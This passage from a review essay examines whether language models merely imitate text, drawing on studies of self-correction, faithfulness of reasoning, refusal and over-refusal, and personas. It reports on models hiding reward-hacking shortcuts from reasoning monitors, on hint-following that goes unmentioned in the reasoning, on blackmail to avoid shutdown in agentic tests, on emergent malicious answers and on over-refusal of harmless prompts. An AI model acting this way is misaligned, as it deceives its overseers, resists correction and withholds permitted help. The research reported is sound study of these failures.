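| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 137 of 168 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) |

Claude repaired nearly three times as many errors as it detected. It probably fixed many of them by solving the problem again and happening to get a different answer, without identifying a mistake. GPT-3.5, by contrast, labelled most of its wrong solutions as wrong but could repair only about a quarter of them.

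Li tested error detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. Without knowing how often GPT-3.5 would have rejected a correct solution, we can't tell whether its 82% reflects skill at finding errors or a tendency to call solutions wrong. Zhang's study includes a model with the opposite tendency. When OLMo-3-7B had to choose between keeping and changing its answers to mathematics problems, it explicitly chose to keep 869 of them and never clearly chose to change one. Only 533 of its answers were right, so at least 336 of those it chose to keep were wrong.

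The hints hurt GPT-3.5 and Claude, but DeepSeek repaired eight errors with them and five without, although Li writes that they hurt all three models. The hints came from the models themselves, so a model that misidentified the faulty step would have tried to fix the wrong one. This experiment therefore can't show whether the models would have benefited from knowing where the error was.

Li also found that the most accurate model, DeepSeek, repaired the smallest share of its errors, and suggests that stronger models make "deeper" mistakes. The models classified 62% of GPT-3.5's errors as calculation slips but only 22% of DeepSeek's, which more often came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly. Li's suggestion is plausible, and the pattern is partly a selection effect, since a model that solves 94% of the problems gets only the hard ones wrong. But each model classified its own errors,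 and DeepSeek's five repairs out of 30 are too few to establish a trend. The 95% confidence interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models.

### How training produced backtracking

All these studies asked for a revision after the model had finished, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to go back over its work in the middle of a solution. The training method explains how that could happen. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions and a program checks their final answers. Each solution then gets a score, called its advantage, that compares it with the rest of the group:

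advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and two of eight solutions are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution has a normalized score of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct solutions slightly more likely and those in the wrong ones slightly less likely. If solutions that include a check are right more often than those that don't, the model will gradually check its work more often.

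This method gives every token in a solution the same score. If the final answer is right, a "wait" that leads nowhere scores the same as one that leads to the correction of a dropped minus sign. We should therefore expect some checks to be useful and others to accomplish nothing, so the word "wait" alone is poor evidence that a model has found a mistake.

Reinforcement learning can only reward re-checking if the base model already does it sometimes. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama models with the same method and collected over a million solutions, some from before this training and some from various points during it. They looked for places where the model switched strategies partway through a solution. These shifts occurred in about 6% of solutions and didn't become more frequent during training, so reinforcement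 learning doesn't seem to have created them in these models.

The same conclusion may not hold for DeepSeek's model. The prompts in this study invited the models to reconsider, which may have produced some of the shifts. The training was also brief, and raised the smallest model's mathematics score only from 31% to 35%. Reinforcement learning on a much larger scale could still have taught a model when to re-check and what to do next, even if the base model could already write a re-check.

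The shifts mostly accompanied wrong answers. On mathematics problems, the smallest model was right in 33% of solutions without a shift and 14% of those with one. Part of the reason is that hard problems lead to both shifts and mistakes. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared solutions to the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8. The remaining gap may not mean that shifts cause mistakes, since a model might change course because a solution is already going badly.

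The study also counts only changes of strategy as shifts, which leaves out much of what people mean by self-correction, such as going back to fix a minus sign. The detector found shifts in at most about 5% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, although that model is known for often re-checking its work. The results are good evidence against sudden flashes of insight in small models, but they are much less informative about ordinary checking.

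d'Aliberti and Ribeiro then had the smallest model try every problem again after a sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider". In mathematics, 50,574 answers went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong, which raised accuracy from 32% to 41%. In crosswords the numbers were 5,380 and 5,004, hardly better than answering again at random. The sentence was the same for every problem and contained no information about whether the first answer was right. So even a very small model could make some use of a second look at mathematics, although its spontaneous changes of strategy rarely helped.

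### Whether written reasoning shows how the model got its answer

Written reasoning can contribute to an answer. Without it, Qwen could hardly translate anything into the invented language of digits. But reasoning that contributes to an answer can still leave out what decided the answer, or describe steps the model didn't take, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1.

Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe an experiment with prompts that hinted at an answer, for example by mentioning that a Stanford professor believed the answer was A. The training rewarded models for giving the hinted answer even when it was wrong. The models learned to follow the hints, and then usually wrote reasoning that argued for A on its merits without mentioning the professor. Models that the researchers had first trained to acknowledge such hints still followed them but almost always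 said so. Whether a model's reasoning honestly describes such a shortcut can therefore depend on its training.

Explanations a model gives after a mistake have a similar problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compares six leading models' explanations of an error with the same models' accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and finds that the explanations do not always match the accuracy and confidence. So a convincing account of what went wrong is not good evidence that the model will avoid the mistake next time.

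Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for example with a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. The run was small and not part of any released model, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

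During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

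Imitation of human text doesn't explain this result well, because the change followed what the training penalised. The result is an equal problem for the view that written reasoning is a transcript of the model's thinking, because the penalty changed what the model wrote about its shortcuts but didn't make it take fewer of them.

*Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes a passage from the report saying that Google now avoids training its models against the programs that monitor their reasoning. thezvi also notes that Argon can often get past such monitors when it has a reason to, but that this makes it worse at hard tasks. That makes sense if the model needs to write out its steps to solve a hard problem, because it can't use the important steps if it leaves them out. It can solve an easy problem without writing the steps down, so its written reasoning could be almost anything.

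## Refusals that depend on constraints

Sometimes an assistant shouldn't do what a user asks, even if it could. The request might cause harm, as when someone wants to get into a former partner's email account. The model might not know the answer, as when someone asks what a stranger had for breakfast. Or the request might conflict with a standing rule, as when a bank has told its chatbot to discuss only accounts and a customer asks for a poem. Models sometimes break such rules late in a conversation even when they can still state them. A request can also conflict with a fact because it contains a false premise. For example, a user might ask in which year Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, when she won only two.

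To decline for the right reason, a model has to take into account the consequences of helping, the information it has, or the relevant rules and facts. In each case, it can write the same sentence, "I can't help with that". It can also write that sentence just because the request contains an alarming word.

### Why refusals test the mimicry account

In ordinary text, a principled refusal seldom follows a request. When someone asks a question on a forum, people who can't or won't answer mostly don't reply, so most replies in the training text are answers. If a question asks what year Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, the most likely continuation is a year, even though she won only two. A base model that continues text this way should therefore rarely refuse, and an assistant that refuses reliably must have learned most of that behaviour in post-training. The difference is probably smaller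 for recent base models, because the web now contains many chatbot transcripts with refusals.

Refusals that depend on constraints count against the idea that assistants respond as people on the internet would. But post-training includes demonstrations, so a defender of the mimicry account can reply that the model imitates the refusals in them. If the model has learned only which wording tends to come before a refusal, it should refuse harmless requests worded like those refused in the demonstrations, and help with harmful requests that are worded differently. A model that responds to the constraint itself should change its answer when the relevant fact changes, but not when only the wording changes.

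### Matched pairs

Researchers can separate these possibilities with matched pairs, which keep the wording nearly fixed and change what the user is asking for. "How do I kill a process?" is a harmless question about stopping a computer program, while "How do I kill a person?" is not. The reverse kind of pair changes the wording and keeps the request the same. A simple score for a set of such pairs is

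discrimination = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones scores 0.8. A model that refuses all requests or none scores 0.

The pair about killing is a fairly weak test, because a model could pass it by learning that "process" after "kill" signals a computing question. A test is harder to pass when the decisive information is elsewhere. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks how to whittle a knife. Claude should explain how, but not if the user adds that the knife is for killing a sister. In another example, a user asks for medical information that a nurse might need. Claude should be more willing to give it if the company running the service says that it works with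 intensive-care teams, and should probably decline if the company says to treat every user as an anonymous member of the public. The user's words are the same in both versions of this second example, so a model that responded only to those words couldn't get both right.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on matched triples of biology prompts. The prompts in each triple set the same task, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, but the first target is an ordinary human protein, the second is a protein from a dangerous microbe, and the third is one under special controls, such as a bacterial toxin. On identical prompts, the models' refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Grok 4.20 discriminated best between risk levels, with a score of 0.79, but ranked only seventh in overall refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of all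 prompts. Because each risk level has the same number of prompts, Kimi must have refused at least 84% of the harmless ones, so its discrimination score can't be above about 0.16.

Grok's score is good evidence that its refusals depended on the target and not just on the kind of task. But a toxin's name is a surface cue, and a model could score well by recognising dangerous names. It also isn't clear that refusing is right, since a researcher may want a protein that binds to a toxin to neutralise it. Weidener and colleagues therefore also wrote 15 prompts that openly ask for harmful results, which any model should refuse. Seven models refused them every time, while three refused only once in 75 attempts.

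Another comparison keeps the topic and changes what the user would receive. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused to provide something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. In 263 cases, the model then never refused in four attempts, compared with about 29 that Jordan would have expected if the rewriting had made no difference. So the topic alone wasn't causing these refusals, but the rewriting also removed phrases that ask for instructions, and the models may have learned to react to those.

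### How often models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal is the clearest sign that a model relies on surface cues. The best-known test for it, XSTest, has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, like the one about killing a process. OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject are newer and harder sets of the same kind. In August 2026, Jordan tested six models on all three sets and on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model itself refused.

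| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

These models now rarely refuse XSTest-style prompts, perhaps partly because developers have known about the test since 2023 and can train on similar prompts. The much higher refusal rates on the newer sets suggest that wording still matters considerably, although some of those prompts may be less harmless than they are labelled. But if only wording mattered, models should refuse these prompts about as often as the harmful ones they resemble. Haiku 4.5, which has the highest refusal rate on FalseReject, still refused harmful requests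 more than twice as often as FalseReject prompts, and Gemini 3 Flash refused them six times as often.

The figures leave out requests that a separate filter blocked before the model could finish a reply. Refusals caused by software around the model matter to users, but they aren't evidence about how the model works. Across all the prompts Jordan tried, a filter stopped 794 requests to Opus 5, while the model itself refused 790. Weidener and colleagues suspect that the refusals they recorded for Anthropic's models also came from the company's software around the model, because 99.8% of them were recorded under the same reason.

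Over-refusal is much rarer in ordinary use, because few people ask questions designed to sound dangerous. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three models with downloadable weights refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Some of the prompts may have been harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals is probably lower.

GPT-5 mini made a different kind of mistake, which fits the mimicry account better. It often began with a refusal phrase and then answered the question. A program that looks for stock refusal phrases counted 32.8% of its replies as refusals, but the models that judged the full replies counted only 20.9%. Answering after such an opening is hard to explain if the phrase reflected a decision not to help, but it might well happen if the model had learned how replies to sensitive questions usually begin.

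High refusal rates on harmful requests aren't a guarantee either, since people can defeat the refusals of current models.

### From rated examples to written reasons

The way developers used to teach refusal explains why models would learn surface cues. Raters compared responses and preferred a refusal when a request was harmful. The training data didn't include the raters' rule, so the model had to infer it from their choices. If most of the refused requests mentioned weapons, "refuse when the request mentions weapons" would earn nearly as much reward as the raters' rule.

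Developers have since tried giving the model the rule itself. In deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI described in December 2024, a model receives a request together with a written safety policy and reasons about how the policy applies before answering. Another model, which also has the policy, grades the results. OpenAI then trains the first model on the best examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it has to recall the relevant parts. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that follow the policy. OpenAI reported that this made models better at refusing harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones.

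This process is still partly imitation, but the model is imitating the application of a rule to a case. Suppose the policy allows general information about locks but not help with breaking into a particular house. A model trained on worked applications of that policy has practised checking the feature that matters, which is whose lock it is. Finished refusals don't show which feature mattered, so a model trained only on them has to infer it.

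In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier constitution for Claude, which was a list of principles (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*). The new document keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to create biological weapons, but mostly explains what Claude should weigh and why. Anthropic said in its announcement that explaining its reasons makes training more likely to produce good values.

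Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to argue a model out of. They worry mainly about what else a model might learn from a rigid rule. A model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone mentions their feelings, even when this doesn't help, might conclude that it is the kind of assistant that cares more about protecting itself than about the user. They also say Claude should avoid calling a request harmful because of its "superficial features".

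One of their suggestions is to imagine the same message coming from a thousand people. If it asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most senders are curious or want to stay safe, and Claude should answer. Claude should be more hesitant if the message asks for detailed instructions for producing a dangerous gas, even though the topic is the same. For some requests, the possible harm is so great that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. The decision depends on who is likely to be asking, how much the answer would benefit them and how much harm it could do, which Claude can't determine from a single alarming word.

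Requesting this kind of judgement in a document does not guarantee that a model will exercise it. Experiments are needed to determine whether training on reasons works better than training on examples.

### Whether reasons carry over to new cases

Researchers at Anthropic compared the two in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In their tests, a model works in a fictional organisation and can advance its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted wrongly 22% of the time, averaged over three tests.

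They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down very similar opportunities, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still turned down the opportunity in every example, but now explained why more often. Training on these examples brought the rate down to about 3%.

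In a third set of examples, which looked nothing like the tests, the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. This set was much smaller but reduced the rate about as much, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% without a last step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better.

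If the model had learned only to copy what the assistant did, the examples closest to the tests should have been enough, and training on advice to a user about a copyright dispute shouldn't have reduced blackmail much. The results are therefore strong evidence against imitation of particular refusals, but weaker evidence against the broader claim that the model imitates a way of reasoning about ethics, since the training examples also included the explanations. The assistant's character may also explain part of the effect, because in another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

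The results also call for caution because the responses with reasons may have been better in other ways, and because the tests measure whether a model acting on its own does something wrong, not whether it declines a user's request. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) is closer to ordinary refusals. It compares models trained on a stock refusal plus a reason with models trained on the reason alone. Those trained only on reasons answered more of the harmless requests that sound harmful. This makes sense if a model can easily learn to link a stock phrase to an alarming word, while a reason has to fit the particular request.

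### How models explain their refusals

If assistants had learned to refuse from people in general, they should usually soften a refusal by apologising, hedging or explaining themselves first, as people do. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with 200 harmful requests and found almost no hedging. About 70% of the refusals called the request wrong or harmful, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% cited an inability to help.

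Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals by the OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in 0–4% by early 2026. People surely didn't stop apologising in those two years, so the change must have come from how the companies trained their models. This fits both the claim that models imitate their demonstrations and the claim that they learned whatever raters preferred.

A model's ethical explanation for a refusal isn't good evidence that ethics caused it, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 wasn't good evidence of how it added. Comparing refusals across different requests is more informative. Models failed to comply with 95% of requests about violent crimes but only 47% of requests for specialised advice, such as medical or legal questions. They also expressed more sympathy when a request concerned suicide or self-harm, though about 40% of those refusals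 still criticised the request.

Li and colleagues mention a further problem that other researchers call "blind refusal", in which a model declines to help someone get around a rule even if the rule is unjust or absurd. Such a model has learned that evading rules is usually wrong but doesn't check whether the particular rule deserves to be followed. The explanation that evading rules is unethical would sound principled even where it was mistaken.

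### Refusals inside the network

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons for a refusal in a model's activations. They built 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as a fact about a nonexistent person, and another asks for something it shouldn't provide, such as private information about a real person. The other two are close variants that the model should answer.

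They subtracted the average activations for the answerable prompts from those for the refused ones. This gives one direction for refusals based on knowledge and one for refusals based on safety. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At the layer where they agreed most, the similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 across six small models. If c is the similarity, and each direction has length 1, then the part of each that lies along their common direction is

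shared part of squared length = (1 + c) / 2

or about 85–90%. The remaining 10–15% is specific to the type of refusal.

The part the two directions share promotes words like "sorry". In the last layers, the difference between the directions separates safety words like "legal" and "privacy" from words about what information is available. In one steering example, adding the parts specific to each direction to the activations also changed the reasons the model gave. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

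These results don't establish that the reasons are an afterthought. A model has to detect something wrong with a request before it can commit to refusing, and safety and knowledge refusals already differed in early layers. A probe trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, while one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58–63% on safety refusals (chance is 50%). Some of the overlap may arise because both kinds of refusal begin with similar words. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that all six models handled as intended, so the results may not apply to borderline requests.

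Over-refusals seem to differ inside a model from refusals of harmful requests. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as translating a question about a poisonous gas into French. The model's refusals of harmful requests shared one general direction in its activations. The direction for over-refusals depended on the task and overlapped only partly with the general one (a similarity of 0.41 at one layer). Activations for an over-refused translation stayed close to those for translations the model did not refuse.

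The results of an earlier study seem to conflict with this. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on three small models to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes classified most over-refused prompts as harmful. Both results can be true, since a probe with only two labels may classify a prompt as harmful when it only partly resembles the harmful ones. The studies also used different prompts. Maskey and colleagues could tell over-refusals from harmful refusals even in the first layer, but they warn that this may only reflect differences in wording between their sets of prompts.

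A single detector for dangerous words would explain Zhang and colleagues' results well, but it would not easily explain why the same model's over-refusals take a different direction for each task. Alarming words evidently affect these models, but their effect depends on what the user wants done with the words.

### Declining when the model doesn't know

A model that imitates people answering questions should nearly always give an answer, right or wrong. The guessing rate is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives an answer anyway:

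guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the remaining 40, the first model answers 24 incorrectly and declines 16, a guessing rate of 60%. The second answers 2 incorrectly and declines 38, a guessing rate of 5%.

Post-training can make a model decline to answer more or less often. Declining can score better than guessing if the developer penalises wrong answers more heavily than missing ones. If the developer treats both the same, guessing can only improve the model's score.

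A low guessing rate doesn't by itself show that a model can tell what it knows. A model that declined 95% of questions at random would also have a rate of 5% or less, but it would answer very few questions correctly. The rate is informative only alongside the model's accuracy, and preferably also a test of how often the model would have been right on the questions it declined.

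## Accounts on which the model imitates a speaker

Someone doing an impression of a politician can go beyond the politician's old speeches and answer a question about a film that came out last week, and the audience will still recognise who they are imitating. A language model could likewise imitate people by producing what a certain kind of speaker would write. Much of the evidence against other versions of the mimicry account doesn't count against this one, because a speaker can write new sentences, apply a rule or refuse a request.

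### From predicting text to playing a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) begins its argument with pretraining. In its example, a story has Linda ask her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To predict that reference, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Text on a forum or in a speech also depends on who wrote it, so a model that predicts text well has to infer something about its author.

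A prompt provides evidence about the author. If the model considers several possible authors, its prediction is an average over them:

p(next text | text so far) = sum over authors of p(author | text so far) × p(next text | author, text so far)

Suppose the text is a list of car maintenance tips. Before the first tip, the model assigns a 90% probability to the author being a careful mechanic, 8% to a joker, and 2% to someone who wants readers to get hurt. The first tip is to ignore squealing brakes. Each author's updated probability is the initial probability times the chance that this author would give a bad tip, divided by the sum of these products, 0.043.

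| Author | At first | Chance of giving a bad tip | After one bad tip | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful mechanic | 90% | 1% | 20.9% | 0.7% |
| Joker | 8% | 30% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| Malicious author | 2% | 50% | 23.3% | 40.7% |

After one bad tip, the chance that the next one is bad rises from 4.3% to 28.6%. The model's predictions about other subjects should change too. If the same author goes on to discuss money, the advice is much more likely to be a joke or to suggest a crime. A network needn't do this calculation explicitly, but if it predicts well, its output should roughly match the result.

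Post-training then favours one character, the assistant. Marks and colleagues suggest that each training example acts as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. They call the strictest version of this idea "fine-tuning = conditioning" and think it is somewhat too strong.

### What stands behind the character

People who accept this argument disagree about what, if anything, is behind the assistant. The pseudonymous writer janus proposed in 2022 that a model like GPT-3 is a simulator, and that the characters it produces are simulacra. The simulator is like the laws of physics, and a simulacrum is like a student whose body obeys them. If the student fails an exam, the failure reflects the student's knowledge rather than the laws of physics. Similarly, janus thinks the model can produce characters with almost any goal without having those goals itself.

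In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) build on this view. They use the game of twenty questions to show that a model doesn't settle on one character in advance. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks some yes-or-no questions, and then gives up. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits, so it had never chosen one. They think the same is true of the character the model plays, with many characters possible at first and fewer as the conversation goes on. They conclude that a chatbot has no true voice and that "it is role-play all the way down".

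Their argument is about base models, and they note that a chatbot could easily avoid the problem by writing the object down in hidden notes. Models that reason in writing can do this as long as the notes stay in their input.

Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities for what is behind the character, but leave the question open. On the "operating system" view, which is close to janus's, the model runs the assistant but has no aims. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, the model has its own aims and wears the assistant as a mask. On the "router" view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that picks which character to play.

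They illustrate the router with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when someone mentions those Olympics. The user would be deceived either way, but in the second case no character lies, so studying the characters' honesty would not reveal the deception.

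The evidence on this question is mixed. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation. It continued the text as part of a computer file, much as a base model might, which one would not expect from an agent hiding behind a mask. But they also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a *user's* message about a coin flip. Heads meant the assistant would get a probability problem, and tails meant it would have to help poison a city's water. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variations, its base model typically gave each side about half. Post-training had evidently changed how the model predicts the user's text as well as the assistant's. A defender of the operating system view can reply that the assistant's traits carry over into other text, so this result doesn't decide the matter either.

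Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary of this work, expresses confidence that the idea explains an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confidence that it is a complete explanation.

### Narrow training with broad effects

If training examples are evidence about the assistant's character, teaching a model one bad habit should also bring out other habits that tend to go with it. Betley and colleagues found such an effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley's team trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

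Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Models trained on good answers to the same kinds of requests did not show the effect. It also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training, so it can't just be a loss of learned refusals.

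They also trained o3-mini by reinforcement learning, rewarding bad answers instead of giving it examples to copy. It too became misaligned in several fields, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona".

Replications show that the effect is real but uneven. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study's 20% misalignment rate came from eight questions its researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and a matching set on secure code for comparison. Only two models, each with over 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of two training runs. One was DeepSeek-V3.1, which they asked to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version trained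 on insecure code wrote that it would "track them down and confront them with a gun", while the version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested four large models on the eight original questions. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better behaviour.

| Model | Before this training | After secure code | After insecure code |
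|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The Qwen models got somewhat worse even after training on secure code, so further training of any kind caused part of their decline. The type of data also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code had only an inconsistent effect on Llama 3.1 70B, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial data raised the misalignment rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 0% to 40.7%.

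A string-level account doesn't predict these results. If a model learned only which tokens follow which, training it on insecure code should make it write more insecure code, and perhaps more code in general. It shouldn't affect what the model writes about betrayal, because the training examples don't mention guns or unfaithful friends. The model must have already learned something that connects careless or harmful code to other harmful behaviour.

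Changing the request in the training examples also tests the speaker account. Marks and colleagues report that when the user in those examples explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. This fits the account, because writing insecure code on request suggests an obliging programmer rather than a malicious one. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which rewording the training data like this lowered GPT-4.1-mini's misalignment from about 20% to 3%, though carefully chosen prompts could still bring much of it back.

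### How literally to take the character

Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's activations down into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after training on bad answers. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

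But several of the other top features respond to sarcasm, satire or scathing reviews, which describe kinds of text as much as kinds of speaker. A sceptic could say that the model has learned to continue a genre. This possibility is a reason not to assume that the model represents a person with a whole personality, but it doesn't support the surface-statistics account, because the genre would still have to carry over from car repair to bank robbery.

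The misaligned models don't all share one evil character either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared 104 combinations of model and training data. Of the pairs with nearly the same overall misalignment rate, 68% differed by more than 20 percentage points on at least one behaviour, most often deception. The speaker account can allow for this if each dataset brings out a different character. But unless its proponents specify the character before anyone has seen the results, the account could explain any pattern of bad behaviour.

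*Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code mixed with examples of good behaviour. The model then seemed well behaved on the standard questions, but gave more misaligned answers when its instructions mentioned coding. This fits the idea that the model infers its character from the situation. It fits almost as well with a simpler association between coding prompts and bad answers, so the speaker account has less of an advantage here.

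Costa and Vicente raise a different problem. If training only selected another character, the model should still be able to play all the others. They had each model answer 30 moral questions as each of 100 characters, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before the training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. After training, the models' answers also varied more when they repeated a question as the same character. So the training seems to have damaged their ability to play characters as well as changing which one they play by default. Much of the damage also occurred with secure code, though, so it isn't specific to misalignment.

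### Persona vectors and drift

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. To find the vector for a trait such as "evil", researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then its opposite, and keep only the responses that clearly match the prompt. As with the directions for refusals, the vector is the difference in average activations between the two sets of responses.

Researchers can then add this vector to the model's activations while it writes. If the vector for evil works, a model asked about a neighbour's lost wallet becomes more likely to suggest keeping the cash.

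If post-training selects from existing characters, such vectors should already exist in base models. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for them at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B and found usable vectors after 0.22% of it. Early vectors still worked on the finished assistant, though they changed considerably, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Humour barely appeared even by the end of pretraining. Evil and sycophancy weakened mainly during training on pairs of better and worse responses, not during training on demonstrations.

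The method can miss traits a model is able to produce. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used a vector from a related model to recover a direction that the standard procedure couldn't extract.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method to measure how closely a model keeps to its default character. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average activations for the roles from those for the ordinary assistant to get an axis. Moving a model's activations away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on another identity. Told that it was a debugger and asked for its name, Qwen 3 32B normally said it was Qwen, but after this change it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. In base models, moving activations toward the assistant end produced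 more descriptions of therapists, consultants and other helpful people.

Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. The models seem mostly to have responded to what the user had just written rather than slipped further on their own each turn, so "drift" is a slightly misleading word for this movement.

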